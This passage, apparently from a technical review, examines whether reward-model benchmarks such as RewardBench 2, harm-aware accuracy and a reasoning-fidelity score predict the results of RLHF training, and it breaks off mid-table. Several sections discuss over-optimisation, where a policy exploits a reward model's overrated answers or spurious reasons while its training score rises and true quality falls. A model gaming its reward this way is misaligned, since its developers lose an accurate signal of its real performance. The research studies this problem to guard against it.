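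They also rescaled each reward model before comparing them, so that its scores had a standard deviation of 1 across 5,000 answers, ten to each of 500 prompts. The total variance is then 1, so a reward variance of 0.26 means that about 26 per cent of the variation is between answers to the same prompt and the rest is between prompts. A reward model can therefore have a low reward variance because it scores some prompts much higher than others, which has no bearing on which answer to a prompt is better. The rescaling then shrinks the score gaps between answers to the same prompt, which may partly explain why training on the gold scores started slowly.

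Razin and colleagues checked this by repeating one Pythia-1B experiment with the reward models rescaled to have the same average variance within prompts. The variance measured before rescaling still had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain in the training score, but only 0.28 with the gain in gold reward. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a higher correlation with the gain in gold reward, at 0.42. The theorem gives the same minimum time for all the rescaled reward models, so it can't explain the remaining differences.

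Some algorithms rescale the scores for each prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average score from each and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the three-answer example, this reduces the difference in the push towards C from 60-fold to about 1.4-fold. It would also almost completely undo the shrinking of scores in the artificial reward model, since a factor of 0.001 cancels when the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. Razin and colleagues tested GRPO with the public reward models, not the artificial one. The best reward model again varied between language models, although all four gave similar gains for Llama-3.2-1B.

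Later studies disagree about whether this division helps. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, dividing speeds up training by making the steps larger on prompts where the objective curves less. On two sets of maths problems, the benefit was greatest in the middle of training; early on, noise could hide it.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that if the noise in the rewards has variance σ² and the algorithm samples K answers per prompt, the squared error of the estimated slope has a minimum proportional to σ²/(K × Var). With a noise variance of 0.0001 in the three-answer example, that minimum is about 1,900 times as high for the accurate reward model as for the inaccurate one. For this reason, Li, Zhang and colleagues left out the division when they trained Llama models with a reward model in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*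 (2025). *MMR1* (2025) adds that prompts with higher reward variance still guarantee a larger minimum improvement per step under GRPO.

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, change the relative spacing of the scores instead of their scale. For each group of answers, their method maximizes the variance of the scores while keeping the same average, staying within a fixed range and never reversing a ranking. If the range is 0 to 1, the accurate reward model's scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 become 0, 0 and 0.06. The variance rises sevenfold, and the push towards C nearly quadruples. But A and B now tie, so the scores no longer correctly rank B above A. Yang and colleagues report that the method made GRPO significantly more efficient.

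### High variance in the wrong direction

Variance measures how strongly a reward model changes the policy, whether or not the change raises gold reward. Suppose a third reward model scores A, B and C at 1, 0.1 and 0, the reverse of the true order. Its variance is 0.21, the highest in the example. Gold reward falls at a rate of 0.052, ten times as fast as the earlier inaccurate model raised it.

RM-Gemma-2B shows a milder form of this. It had the highest variance for all six policies and was the least accurate on their answers. Its score always rose the most during training, but it never gave the largest gain in gold reward. With Pythia-2.8B, its score rose by 0.58 and gold reward by 0.09, while GRM-Llama-3.2-3B's score rose by 0.29 and gold reward by 0.17. A developer who looked only at the training score would have picked the worst of the four reward models.

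High variance can also make training less stable. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that when a long answer gets a single score at the end, variable scores make it harder to estimate how much each word contributed, especially early in training. PPO's updates then become more sensitive to the step-size limits and KL penalty.

Even a mostly accurate reward model needs closer monitoring if its variance is high. The policy moves further with each step, so gold reward can peak much earlier in the run. A developer who switches to such a reward model and keeps the old number of steps may train well past the peak.

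## RewardBench 2: good for picking answers, weak for training (2025)

A leaderboard could still help a developer reject bad reward models or choose one for best-of-N, even if the best reward model depends on the policy. Malik and colleagues tested both uses with RewardBench 2. Its scores predicted best-of-N results well. For PPO, the scores could be used to rule out very bad reward models but not to rank the decent ones, and training with the three highest-scoring models produced some of the weakest policies.

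### One right answer among four

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70 per cent are previously unreleased questions that people had typed into a chatbot. Malik and colleagues made sure that no prompt appeared in any of twenty widely used evaluations, so a link between benchmark scores and downstream results can't come from shared prompts.

| Domain | Prompts | Right answer | Wrong answers |
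|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain factual errors, often subtle ones |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Break the constraint |
| Maths | 183 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request that a model should not fulfil | Comply with it |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different question |
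| Ties | 102 | Any of several equally good answers | Incorrect |

Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and a reward model passes only if it gives the right answer the highest score, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one prompt in Ties counts almost five times as much as one in Focus.

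Most of the answers came from a pool of 20 language models. The variety matters because reward models ranked text from their own base model, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. A benchmark with answers from a single model would favour reward models related to that model.

The Ties domain tests the gaps between scores as well as their order. Suppose the prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", and a reward model gives red 5.0, green 2.0, blue 1.6 and brown 1.0. Every right answer outscores the wrong one, so the reward model passes the accuracy part. The domain's score also depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Here it does not, because red leads blue by 3.4 and blue leads brown by only 0.6. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of red against blue by 30 but those of blue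 against brown by only 1.8, so training would mainly teach the policy to say "red".

### Best-of-N: a correlation of 0.87

For the best-of-N study, Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly documented chat model that the Allen Institute for AI made by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The model generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven evaluations of maths, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt.

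The average result of these picks had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. With 113 reward models, the 95 per cent interval is 0.82 to 0.91, far narrower than the interval for PPE's nine models. But this interval is somewhat too narrow, because many of the 113 are the team's own reward models, which share a few base models and two preference datasets.

Factuality scores predicted the average result best. Maths scores predicted results especially well on the two maths evaluations, GSM8K and MATH, and on the coding evaluation, HumanEval+. The benchmark was less predictive for IFEval, which tests instruction following, and PopQA, which tests factual knowledge, but results on those two also had little relation to results on the other evaluations. Focus and Ties scores were less predictive than scores in the other domains, probably because none of the seven evaluations directly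 measures those skills.

The choice of policy strengthened the correlation. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but so many of their 16 answers were correct that the reward model's choice mattered little. When a policy already does well on a task, best-of-N will probably help less and correlate less with benchmark scores.

### PPO: a plateau above a low threshold

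In the PPO study, Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with each of 17 reward models, using prompts from Tulu 3's preference data. They averaged each policy's results over nine benchmarks. Before PPO, Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which was trained on the same preference data, averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
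| From a Tulu 3 model, trained on Tulu data or a mix that includes it | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| From Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| From Tulu 3 8B SFT, trained only on other data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The nine reward models in the top row, which match the policy in both origin and data, differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2. The lowest-scoring of the nine produced a policy averaging 60.2, and the highest-scoring produced one averaging 59.8. Benchmark scores mattered only below that range, where reward models scoring 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 produced policies averaging 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0.

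Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, had already found a similar plateau with an older policy, Tulu 2 13B. They trained four reward models, using two sizes (13 and 70 billion parameters) and two training sets (UltraFeedback alone and a larger mixture). The reward models scored between 61.0 and 79.8 on the first RewardBench, and best-of-16 sampling with them gave gains of 5.8 to 10.3 points. After PPO, however, the four policies averaged between 61.6 and 62.8 over 11 evaluations, and the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average.

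A plateau in average scores can hide differences that matter for a particular use, such as a maths tutor. The 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback raised the policy's accuracy on GSM8K from 46 to 58 per cent, while the other three raised it to only 51 to 53.

Malik and colleagues' reporting method also narrows the differences between reward models. For each reward model, they tried several training settings and reported the best intermediate checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy from partway through the run. A policy that peaks early and then collapses therefore looks as good as one that stays at its peak. A developer who can evaluate only the final policy may find larger differences. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* instead averages three runs with different random seeds for every combination of reward model and policy.

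*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes a similar pattern in practice. Reward models that scored low on the first RewardBench typically led to poor policies, but the highest-scoring one did not necessarily lead to the best policy. The report attributes this partly to the benchmark and partly to chance variation in RLHF.

### What a correlation of −0.26 means

Among the nine matched reward models, the Pearson correlation between RewardBench 2 score and PPO result is −0.26. Adding the three models with flipped labels raises it to 0.88, because including weak models inflates the correlation.

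The negative figure is too uncertain to show that better scores produce worse policies. Because there are so few reward models, its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.79 to 0.49, and a benchmark unrelated to the outcome would give a value at least this far from zero about half the time.

Chance may account for most of the differences among these nine policies. Two of the reward models have the same starting model, data, learning rate and number of passes over the data, but their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. Half the squared difference between those scores estimates the variance due to chance, and it comes to 0.32, while the variance of all nine scores is only 0.15. An estimate from one pair is very rough, but it suggests that the nine policies could differ only by chance. If so, no test of the reward models could predict the policies' order.

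The narrow range of benchmark scores is only part of the explanation, because the relation between benchmark score and PPO result also flattens out. A straight line fitted to all 12 reward models rises by 0.3 points of PPO result for each point on RewardBench 2. Over the range of the nine models, from 49.8 to 68.5, the line predicts an improvement of 5.5 points, but PPO results did not improve.

Picking the top scorer among the nine reward models gives a policy that scores 59.8, close to the best available at 60.7, so the benchmark would not have led a developer to a bad choice. The benchmark scores also correlate at 0.71 with the same nine models' best-of-N results, although the correlation falls to 0.35 without the lowest scorer. For PPO, a benchmark score of about 50 was enough, and higher scores brought no measurable gain.

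### When the reward model comes from elsewhere

The pass mark did not work for the other five reward models. All five scored above 65 on RewardBench 2, but their policies scored only between 54.5 and 58.5 after PPO. Across these five and the nine matched models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and PPO result was −0.72, and the top-scoring reward model produced the worst of the 14 policies.

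Some of the reward models differ in only one respect, which helps separate the causes. All the models in the next table were trained at the same learning rate for one pass over their data. "Skywork" is a set of 80,000 preference pairs that its developers selected from existing datasets, and "Tulu" is the set of 270,000 pairs that also supplied the PPO prompts.

| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | PPO result |
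|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.5 and 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 54.5 and 55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 58.5 |

Starting the reward model from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct led to a drop of 3 to 6 points. This is surprising because that model and the policy both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in their later training. Reward models made from a later stage of Tulu 3 than the policy did not lead to the same drop. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained.

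RewardBench 2 does not establish why this happens. The Llama-based reward models picked the best answers in the best-of-16 study. Those answers came from the same policy that PPO then trained, so the reward models could evidently judge that policy's initial answers. Over-optimisation late in the run is also an unlikely cause, because the results come from the best checkpoint, and one of these policies never got more than 0.4 points above its starting level. Low reward variance might explain both facts, because it would slow training without affecting best-of-N, but that is only a guess.

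Training the reward model on Skywork pairs alone lowered performance by less, about 1 to 2 points. Malik and colleagues attribute the loss to PPO prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data. Consistent with this, Ivison and colleagues found that their weakest reward model produced a policy that was worse at maths when the PPO prompts came from outside the reward model's training data, even if they were maths prompts. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that prompts new to the reward model often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so its developers used only prompts from the reward model's preference data.

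But the answers in the preference pairs may also matter. The Tulu pairs include answers written by Tulu 3 8B SFT itself. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a reward model trained on the policy's own answers led to a win rate of 26.8 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent for one trained on a stronger model's answers to the same prompts. The Tulu set is also more than three times as large as Skywork, so size rather than mismatch could explain part of the gap.

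Other benchmarks also fail to detect these problems. Malik and colleagues scored the same 17 reward models on four other tests. The table shows the PPO result from choosing the top scorer on each test, first from all 14 reward models with ordinary labels and then from the nine matched ones. Two figures in a cell indicate a tie for the top score.

| Test | Top of all 14 | Top of the nine matched |
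|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 54.5 | 59.8 |
| First RewardBench | 56.4 | 60.4 |
| RM-Bench | 55.8 | 59.8 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 54.5 | 59.8 or 59.9 |
| PPE, human votes | 56.4 or 59.5 | 59.5 |
| Best-of-16 on the seven evaluations | 54.5 | 60.4 |

On the first RewardBench, all five mismatched reward models scored higher than all nine matched ones. Even choosing by best-of-16 results, which measure real performance with the right policy, would have led to the worst choice. Considering only matched reward models would have helped more than switching from any of these tests to another.

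### Later evidence on lineage

Malik and colleagues' evidence against mismatched lineage comes from three reward models and one policy. They used only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as Tulu 3, because PPO is complicated to run otherwise. That excluded other families, such as Qwen, so the experiment does not show whether a less closely related reward model would do even worse.

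Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, trained the same starting policy by GRPO with 17 reward models built on various base models. Their own benchmark tests whether a reward model can pick the culturally appropriate answer from four. Scores on it correlated with the policies' results on cultural tasks with an r² above 0.6, compared with below 0.1 for a translated version of the first RewardBench. A benchmark that closely matches the task can therefore predict training results even when the reward models have different base models. A large penalty for mismatched lineage would have made that difficult, but a small one is still possible.

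*Nemotron-Cascade* is a clearer counterexample. It used a reward model based on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to train separate policies with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and their scores on Arena-Hard, a chat test, rose by 18 to 20 points. However, the prompts came from the reward model's training data, and larger reward models handle unfamiliar answers better, according to the report. Either the familiar prompts or the reward model's size could have made up for a difference in lineage.

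*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) used one set of reward models to train InternLM, Llama and Qwen policies with PPO. A Llama 3.1 policy gained 9.0 per cent on average over 20 benchmarks when trained with the reward model POLAR-7B, and finished 6.7 per cent ahead of one trained with WorldPM-72B-UltraFeedback, which comes from a Qwen model. The second policy therefore gained only about 2 per cent. This smaller gain could reflect a penalty for mismatched lineage, but the two reward models differ in many other ways. POLAR-7B also trained clearly better policies than POLAR-1.8B, although the two did about equally well on preference tests, which is an exception to the plateau.

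Training can fail even when the reward model and policy share a lineage. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared several reward models made from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using the closely related Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy. Three of them gave similar results with best-of-N, but the policies trained with two of those three quickly deteriorated under PPO. *R-Align* (2026) reports a similar split between two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before judging. They had comparable scores on RewardBench 2 and two other tests, yet a Qwen3-8B policy trained with one of them, RRM-32B, collapsed. The other reward model, Qwen3-14B, is from the same family as the policy, but one comparison isn't enough to tell whether this made the difference.

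### Copying the recipe

For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise developers to take the top reward model's recipe (its data and training method) and apply it to a model from their own policy's lineage, rather than download the reward model itself. In their experiment, the recipe that combined Tulu and Skywork pairs produced a reward model that scored about 72 on RewardBench 2 when applied to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and one that scored 68 when applied to Tulu 3 8B SFT. Training with the lower-scoring reward model produced a policy that scored 5 to 6 points higher.

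The advice depends on a recipe keeping its value on another base model, which it largely did on RewardBench 2. For all five chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that the team tried, the combined data gave the best reward model, followed by Skywork alone and then Tulu alone. *PoEM* (2026) adds evidence from a stronger recipe. It compared Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model on RewardBench 2 when Malik and colleagues published their results, with five smaller reward models built on various Llama and Qwen models and trained on the same preference data. A weighted sum of the five models' scores accounted for 87 per cent of the variance in the top model's scores among answers to the same prompt. Nine reward models from other groups accounted for only 55 per cent, although their lower quality may explain some of that gap.

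*PoEM* also trained one policy with the smaller version based on Llama-3.2-3B and another with the version based on Qwen3-4B. Both scored about as high on the top reward model as a policy trained directly with that model. The same recipe thus worked on two model families, at least one of which was not the policy's own. But the top reward model also did the scoring, so the policies would still have scored well if they had learned errors that the smaller models shared with it.

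The plateau weakens the case for copying the top recipe. Among the matched reward models, the combined data gave PPO results of 59.8 to 60.4, and the Tulu data alone gave 59.5 to 60.7. A developer planning PPO has little to gain from a recipe that raises the benchmark score from 60 to 68, though it may well help with best-of-N.

Copying a training recipe exactly can even make the policy worse. Reward models trained only on Skywork preference pairs scored higher on the benchmark than those trained only on Tulu pairs, but they produced worse policies because the Skywork pairs did not suit the rest of the training run. A developer who adopts another team's preference data should add pairs built from the prompts that PPO will use, preferably with answers from the policy itself.

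## Counting which errors matter (2026)

Accuracy treats all wrong rankings as equally bad and all right ones as equally good. In 2026, several teams tried to weigh rankings by their effect on training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, by the Princeton researchers who had studied reward variance, identifies which errors slow a policy's improvement and which are harmless. *R-Align* gives a generative reward model credit for a right verdict only if its written reasons are also right. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *Personalized RewardBench* from pairs of answers in which one suits a particular user better. Each team then trained policies to see whether its scores predicted the results.

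### How an error affects training

The Princeton theory uses a simplified policy in which a fixed list of numbers φ(y), called features, describes each answer y. Multiplying the features by the policy's weights and adding up the results gives the answer's logit, and its probability is proportional to e^logit. If training follows the exact slope of the average score, the logit of y changes at the rate

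π(y)A(y)‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z)A(z)⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩,

where the sum runs over all other answers z. Here π is an answer's current probability, and A is its advantage, which is its score minus the policy's average score. ‖φ(y)‖ is the length of the feature list. The inner product ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ is positive for similar answers and zero for unrelated ones. The first term is the push an answer gets from its own score, and the sum is the push it gets from the scores of other answers.

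Errors on low-scored answers are usually benign. If the policy's average score is 0.4, answers scored 0.3 and −0.5 both have a negative advantage. The average score never falls during this kind of training, so their advantages stay negative and both answers become less likely. An error can do harm, however, if it underrates the best available answer.

Errors on unlikely answers are also benign for a while, because π(y) multiplies the push. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that wrong scores change no probability by more than ε up to time T if the wrongly scored answers have a total starting probability of at most 2ε/(Δe^(10B²T)), where Δ is the largest error and B is the length of the longest feature list. With Δ = 2, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about one in 2 million for T = 1 and one in 50 billion for T = 2. Because the limit shrinks so quickly as training goes on, the guarantee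 doesn't contradict the earlier example, in which an overrated answer with a starting probability of 0.1 per cent took over under strong optimisation.

### Why underrating a mediocre answer can help

The paper illustrates beneficial errors with five unrelated answers. The table shows the push on each answer at the start of training, first with the gold rewards as scores and then with the mediocre answer's score lowered to −1.

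| Answer | Starting probability | Gold reward | Push | Altered score | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | −1 | −0.050 |
| Each of three bad answers | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

An answer becomes more likely only if its push exceeds the probability-weighted average push. With the gold rewards, that average is 0.135, which is above the best answer's push, so the best answer becomes less likely at first even though it has the highest score. The policy settles on the mediocre answer and stays there for a very long time because the best answer has become rare. With the altered scores, the average is −0.027, and the best answer becomes more likely from the start. A rough calculation from the same equation puts the time for the best answer to reach a probability of one half at about 10 units with the altered scores and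 roughly 10,000 with the gold rewards.

The paper's theorem relates this delay to the best answer's starting probability, p. Training on the gold rewards takes time at least proportional to p^(−14/13), while training on the altered scores takes time at most proportional to 1/p. The difference between these bounds grows without limit as p shrinks, although p must fall by a factor of 8,192 to double their ratio. The theorem gives only a minimum delay, so the actual delay may be longer.

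With the altered scores, gold reward initially falls at a rate of 0.0085, while with the gold rewards it rises at 0.23. A developer who stopped early would see the error's harm but not its later benefit. Initial reward variance would not have predicted that benefit either, since it is 0.82 with the gold rewards and only 0.19 with the altered scores.

Similarity between answers can remove the problem. If the best and mediocre answers share much of their content, the inner product of their features might be 0.5. The mediocre answer's push of 0.40 then adds 0.20 to the best answer's 0.05, for a total of 0.25. This is above the new average of about 0.16, so the best answer becomes more likely from the start. If the features point in opposite directions, the delay is longer than in the table, and the policy may never reach the best answer.

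By the same reasoning, two kinds of error are harmful. If a bad answer scores higher than the best one, training can end with the bad answer, which is the familiar case of over-optimisation. If a bad answer scores above the policy's average but below the best answer, and the policy is more likely to produce it than the best answer, the policy can get stuck on it for a long time.

A test with real language models supports this account. The researchers added two checkable instructions to each prompt, such as starting with a verb and beginning each word with the next letter of the alphabet. When they gave Qwen3-1.7B half the reward for each instruction it followed, it learned only the easier one. When they rewarded only answers that met both, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Both schemes tended to work when the two instructions were about equally hard at the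 start.

The theory assumes exact gradients, as does the theorem on reward variance. It also covers only a single prompt with fixed features, whereas a real policy's features change during training, and training on one prompt affects its outputs for others.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Developers can't sort errors exactly into these categories, because they don't have the gold rewards. Harm-aware accuracy uses what they do have. Instead of always requiring the chosen answer to score highest, it lets a reward model pass a test item if

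highest score for a rejected answer < max(score for the chosen answer, v̄),

where v̄ is its average score for ten answers that the policy writes to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives the chosen answer 0.2 and the rejected answer 0.6. If v̄ is 0.9, the item counts as a pass, because training will push both answers down. If v̄ is 0.4, training would push the rejected answer up, so the item counts as a failure.

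The rule can only turn failures into passes. If the policy already writes much better answers than those in the test, nearly every reward model will pass nearly every item. The rule also does not penalize a reward model for giving a low score to an excellent chosen answer.

A weighted version gives more influence to items whose answers the policy is likely to write. Each answer's factor is π(y)^(1/length), the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and an item's weight is the product of its answers' factors. A pair with factors of 0.8 and 0.7 has a weight of 0.56, nearly three times the 0.20 of a pair with factors of 0.5 and 0.4. Without the 1/length exponent, items with long answers would have almost no weight.

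To test these measures, the researchers trained four policies with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, for 156 runs. They used RLOO with about 9,800 UltraFeedback prompts, and ArmoRM supplied the gold reward. They measured accuracy on 500 of the training prompts. The table shows each measure's Spearman correlation with the gain in gold reward, calculated from the paper's appendix. The last two columns give regret, which is the share of the best available gain that a developer loses by picking the reward model that scores highest.

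| Policy | Plain accuracy | Harm-aware | Harm-aware, weighted | Regret, plain | Regret, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 0.12 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 3% | 3% |

The harm-aware rule improved the correlations for the two Llama policies and barely changed them for the others. It changed hardly any passes for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, probably because the untuned policy writes such poor answers that even the rejected answers in the test score above its average.

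The improvement in regret is fragile. Plain accuracy ranks Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B first, while the harm-aware rule ranks GRM-Llama3.2-3B first for both Llama policies. Training with GRM did produce the best policy in each case, but its lead over OffsetBias was only two prompts out of 500 for the larger policy and four for the smaller. For OLMo, the same switch led to a worse choice.

Even a correlation of 0.41 is weak evidence with 13 reward models, since its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.8. When a GPT model rather than ArmoRM judged the policies, the harm-aware rule raised the correlation for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 0.01 to 0.55, but changed the correlations for the other three policies by no more than 0.03. With prompts from another dataset, WildChat-IF, the correlation for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was −0.26 with plain accuracy and −0.15 with the harm-aware rule.

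When Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B replaced ArmoRM as the gold model, the correlations for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct were much higher, at 0.76 with plain accuracy and 0.89 with the harm-aware rule. However, five of the 13 reward models came from the same Skywork series as the new gold model, and these five produced the five largest gains. The high correlations may therefore reflect preferences that the series shares rather than a better test.

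No version of accuracy predicted the worst failure. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward ranked sixth of 13 by plain accuracy and joint eighth by the harm-aware rule. After training with it, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost 1.9 points of gold reward, and the GPT judge preferred its answers to the original policy's in fewer than 1 per cent of comparisons. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward scored 39.0 on RewardBench 2, but a cutoff high enough to exclude it would also have excluded RM-Gemma-2B, which scored 30.6 and produced the second-best policy for both Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo.

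The Princeton researchers conclude that adjusting accuracy may not be enough, because any measure based only on rankings leaves out how much better one answer is than another.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A test of a generative reward model can check its written reasons as well as its verdict. In one example from *R-Align*, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer to the clinical one, but the reason it gives is that the sympathetic answer has a bulleted list. The verdict still counts as correct in an accuracy score, but a policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write lists.

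The researchers, at StepFun and Tsinghua University, developed their test to explain the result mentioned earlier, in which a Qwen3-8B policy collapsed when trained with RRM-32B as the reward model but not with Qwen3-14B. Both runs used PPO. The reward was +1 if the reward model preferred the policy's answer to a fixed reference answer, and −1 if it didn't. Answers much longer than the reference also got −1. The reward rose steadily in both runs, so the collapse showed only on outside tests of general chat, science, coding and instruction following.

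The table compares the two reward models on three sets of preference pairs. "Wrong reasons" is the share of right verdicts that have faulty reasons, which the paper calls spurious correctness. "Both right" is the share of all pairs with a right verdict and sound reasons, which the paper calls the fidelity score. The fidelity score equals accuracy multiplied by one minus the "wrong reasons" share.

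| Test | Reward model | Accuracy | Wrong reasons | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | Qwen3-14B | 87.9% | 20.1% | 70.2% |
| RewardBench 2 | RRM-32B | 88.5% | 36.7% | 56.0% |
| PPE, human votes | Qwen3-14B | 65.2% | 36.9% | 41.1% |
| PPE, human votes | RRM-32B | 65.1% | 62.4% | 24.5% |

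Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judges the reasons. It first writes a reference explanation for each pair. For HelpSteer3, it merges the comments of several human annotators. For the other two sets, it is given only the label showing which answer is preferred, and it writes a justification for that choice. It then extracts the decisive points from the reference and checks whether the reward model named them, counting vague reasons as wrong.

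This procedure is least convincing for the PPE votes, because nobody recorded why the voters chose as they did. Gemini 3 Pro may supply a good reason that no voter had. Its own reasons also agreed with the references it supplied more often than any other model's did, as one would expect. The human check covered only 53 HelpSteer3 verdicts, all from Qwen3-14B. Gemini's decisions on these had an F1 score of 0.90 against the annotators', where 1 means complete agreement.

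*R-Align* reports that the fidelity score predicted the average results of the trained policies far better than accuracy did. The paper doesn't give the number of reward models it used, but its figures are consistent with seven: RRM-32B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, and two more versions of each Qwen model that the team trained. The last two columns of the next table exclude RRM-32B.

| Test | Accuracy, all seven | Fidelity score, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity score, without RRM-32B |
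|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The fidelity score still does better than accuracy without RRM-32B, but its large advantage comes mostly from that one reward model. The other six are also closely related. For each Qwen model, the team trained one version to give correct verdicts and another to give correct verdicts with approved reasons, using references from Gemini 3 Pro. The second version had a higher fidelity score almost by design, and it also trained the better policy. The correlation therefore partly reflects the success of the training method rather than the score's ability to rank unrelated reward models.

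Training on verdicts alone raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent. The policy trained with this version averaged 59.4 over eight benchmarks, slightly above the 59.1 for the original Qwen3-14B, even though the fidelity score fell. The policy trained with the version that used both verdicts and reasons averaged 61.7, with most of its advantage coming from chat tests.

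The policy's reward depends only on the verdict, not on the written reasons. Checking the reasons therefore helps only if they show what the verdict was based on, but a language model can write a sound explanation for a choice it made on other grounds. Ordinary reward models give a score without reasons, so this test cannot be used on them.

A judge does not need to write out reasons to give good training results, either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared 4-billion-parameter judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The best policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803, compared with 961 for a policy trained with a verdict-only judge. The policy that peaked at 803 then fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of a policy trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge. The choice between those two reasoning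 judges would therefore depend on when training stops. In a separate experiment with judges saved at different points in their own training, the most accurate judge did not train the best policy.

*EnGRICH* (2026) trained the same Qwen3-4B policy with each of four frozen generative reward models, keeping the prompts, settings and number of samples identical. This well-controlled comparison can show which of the four methods makes the best reward model, but four policies are too few to show whether a quick test of a reward model predicts downstream results.

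### Pairs that differ in one user's wishes

A reward model can also be accurate on differences that don't matter to the person asking. Ma and colleagues started with 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. The questions came from the LaMP-QA dataset, which lists what each user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a chosen answer that covered those points and a rejected answer that avoided them. One user asked about a problem at work and wanted advice on talking to a supervisor. The chosen answer gave that advice, while the rejected one discussed only technical matters.

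Human annotators rated both answers from 1 to 5. For meeting the user's own wishes, the chosen answers averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. Ma and colleagues say that the answers differ only in this respect, but the rejected answers also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness. This may partly explain why the best reward model reached about 75 per cent accuracy without any information about the user. Gemini 3 Flash reached 98 to 99 per cent when it received the list of wishes, so the labels are consistent.

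Ma and colleagues compared benchmarks by using six reward models for best-of-16 selection and PPO with a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A larger Qwen model judged how well the answers met each user's wishes. The two other benchmarks come from an earlier personalised test set, based on Chatbot Arena and on PRISM, a collection of feedback from people in many countries.

| Benchmark | Spearman, best-of-16 | Spearman, PPO | NDCG, best-of-16 | NDCG, PPO |
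|---|---|---|---|---|
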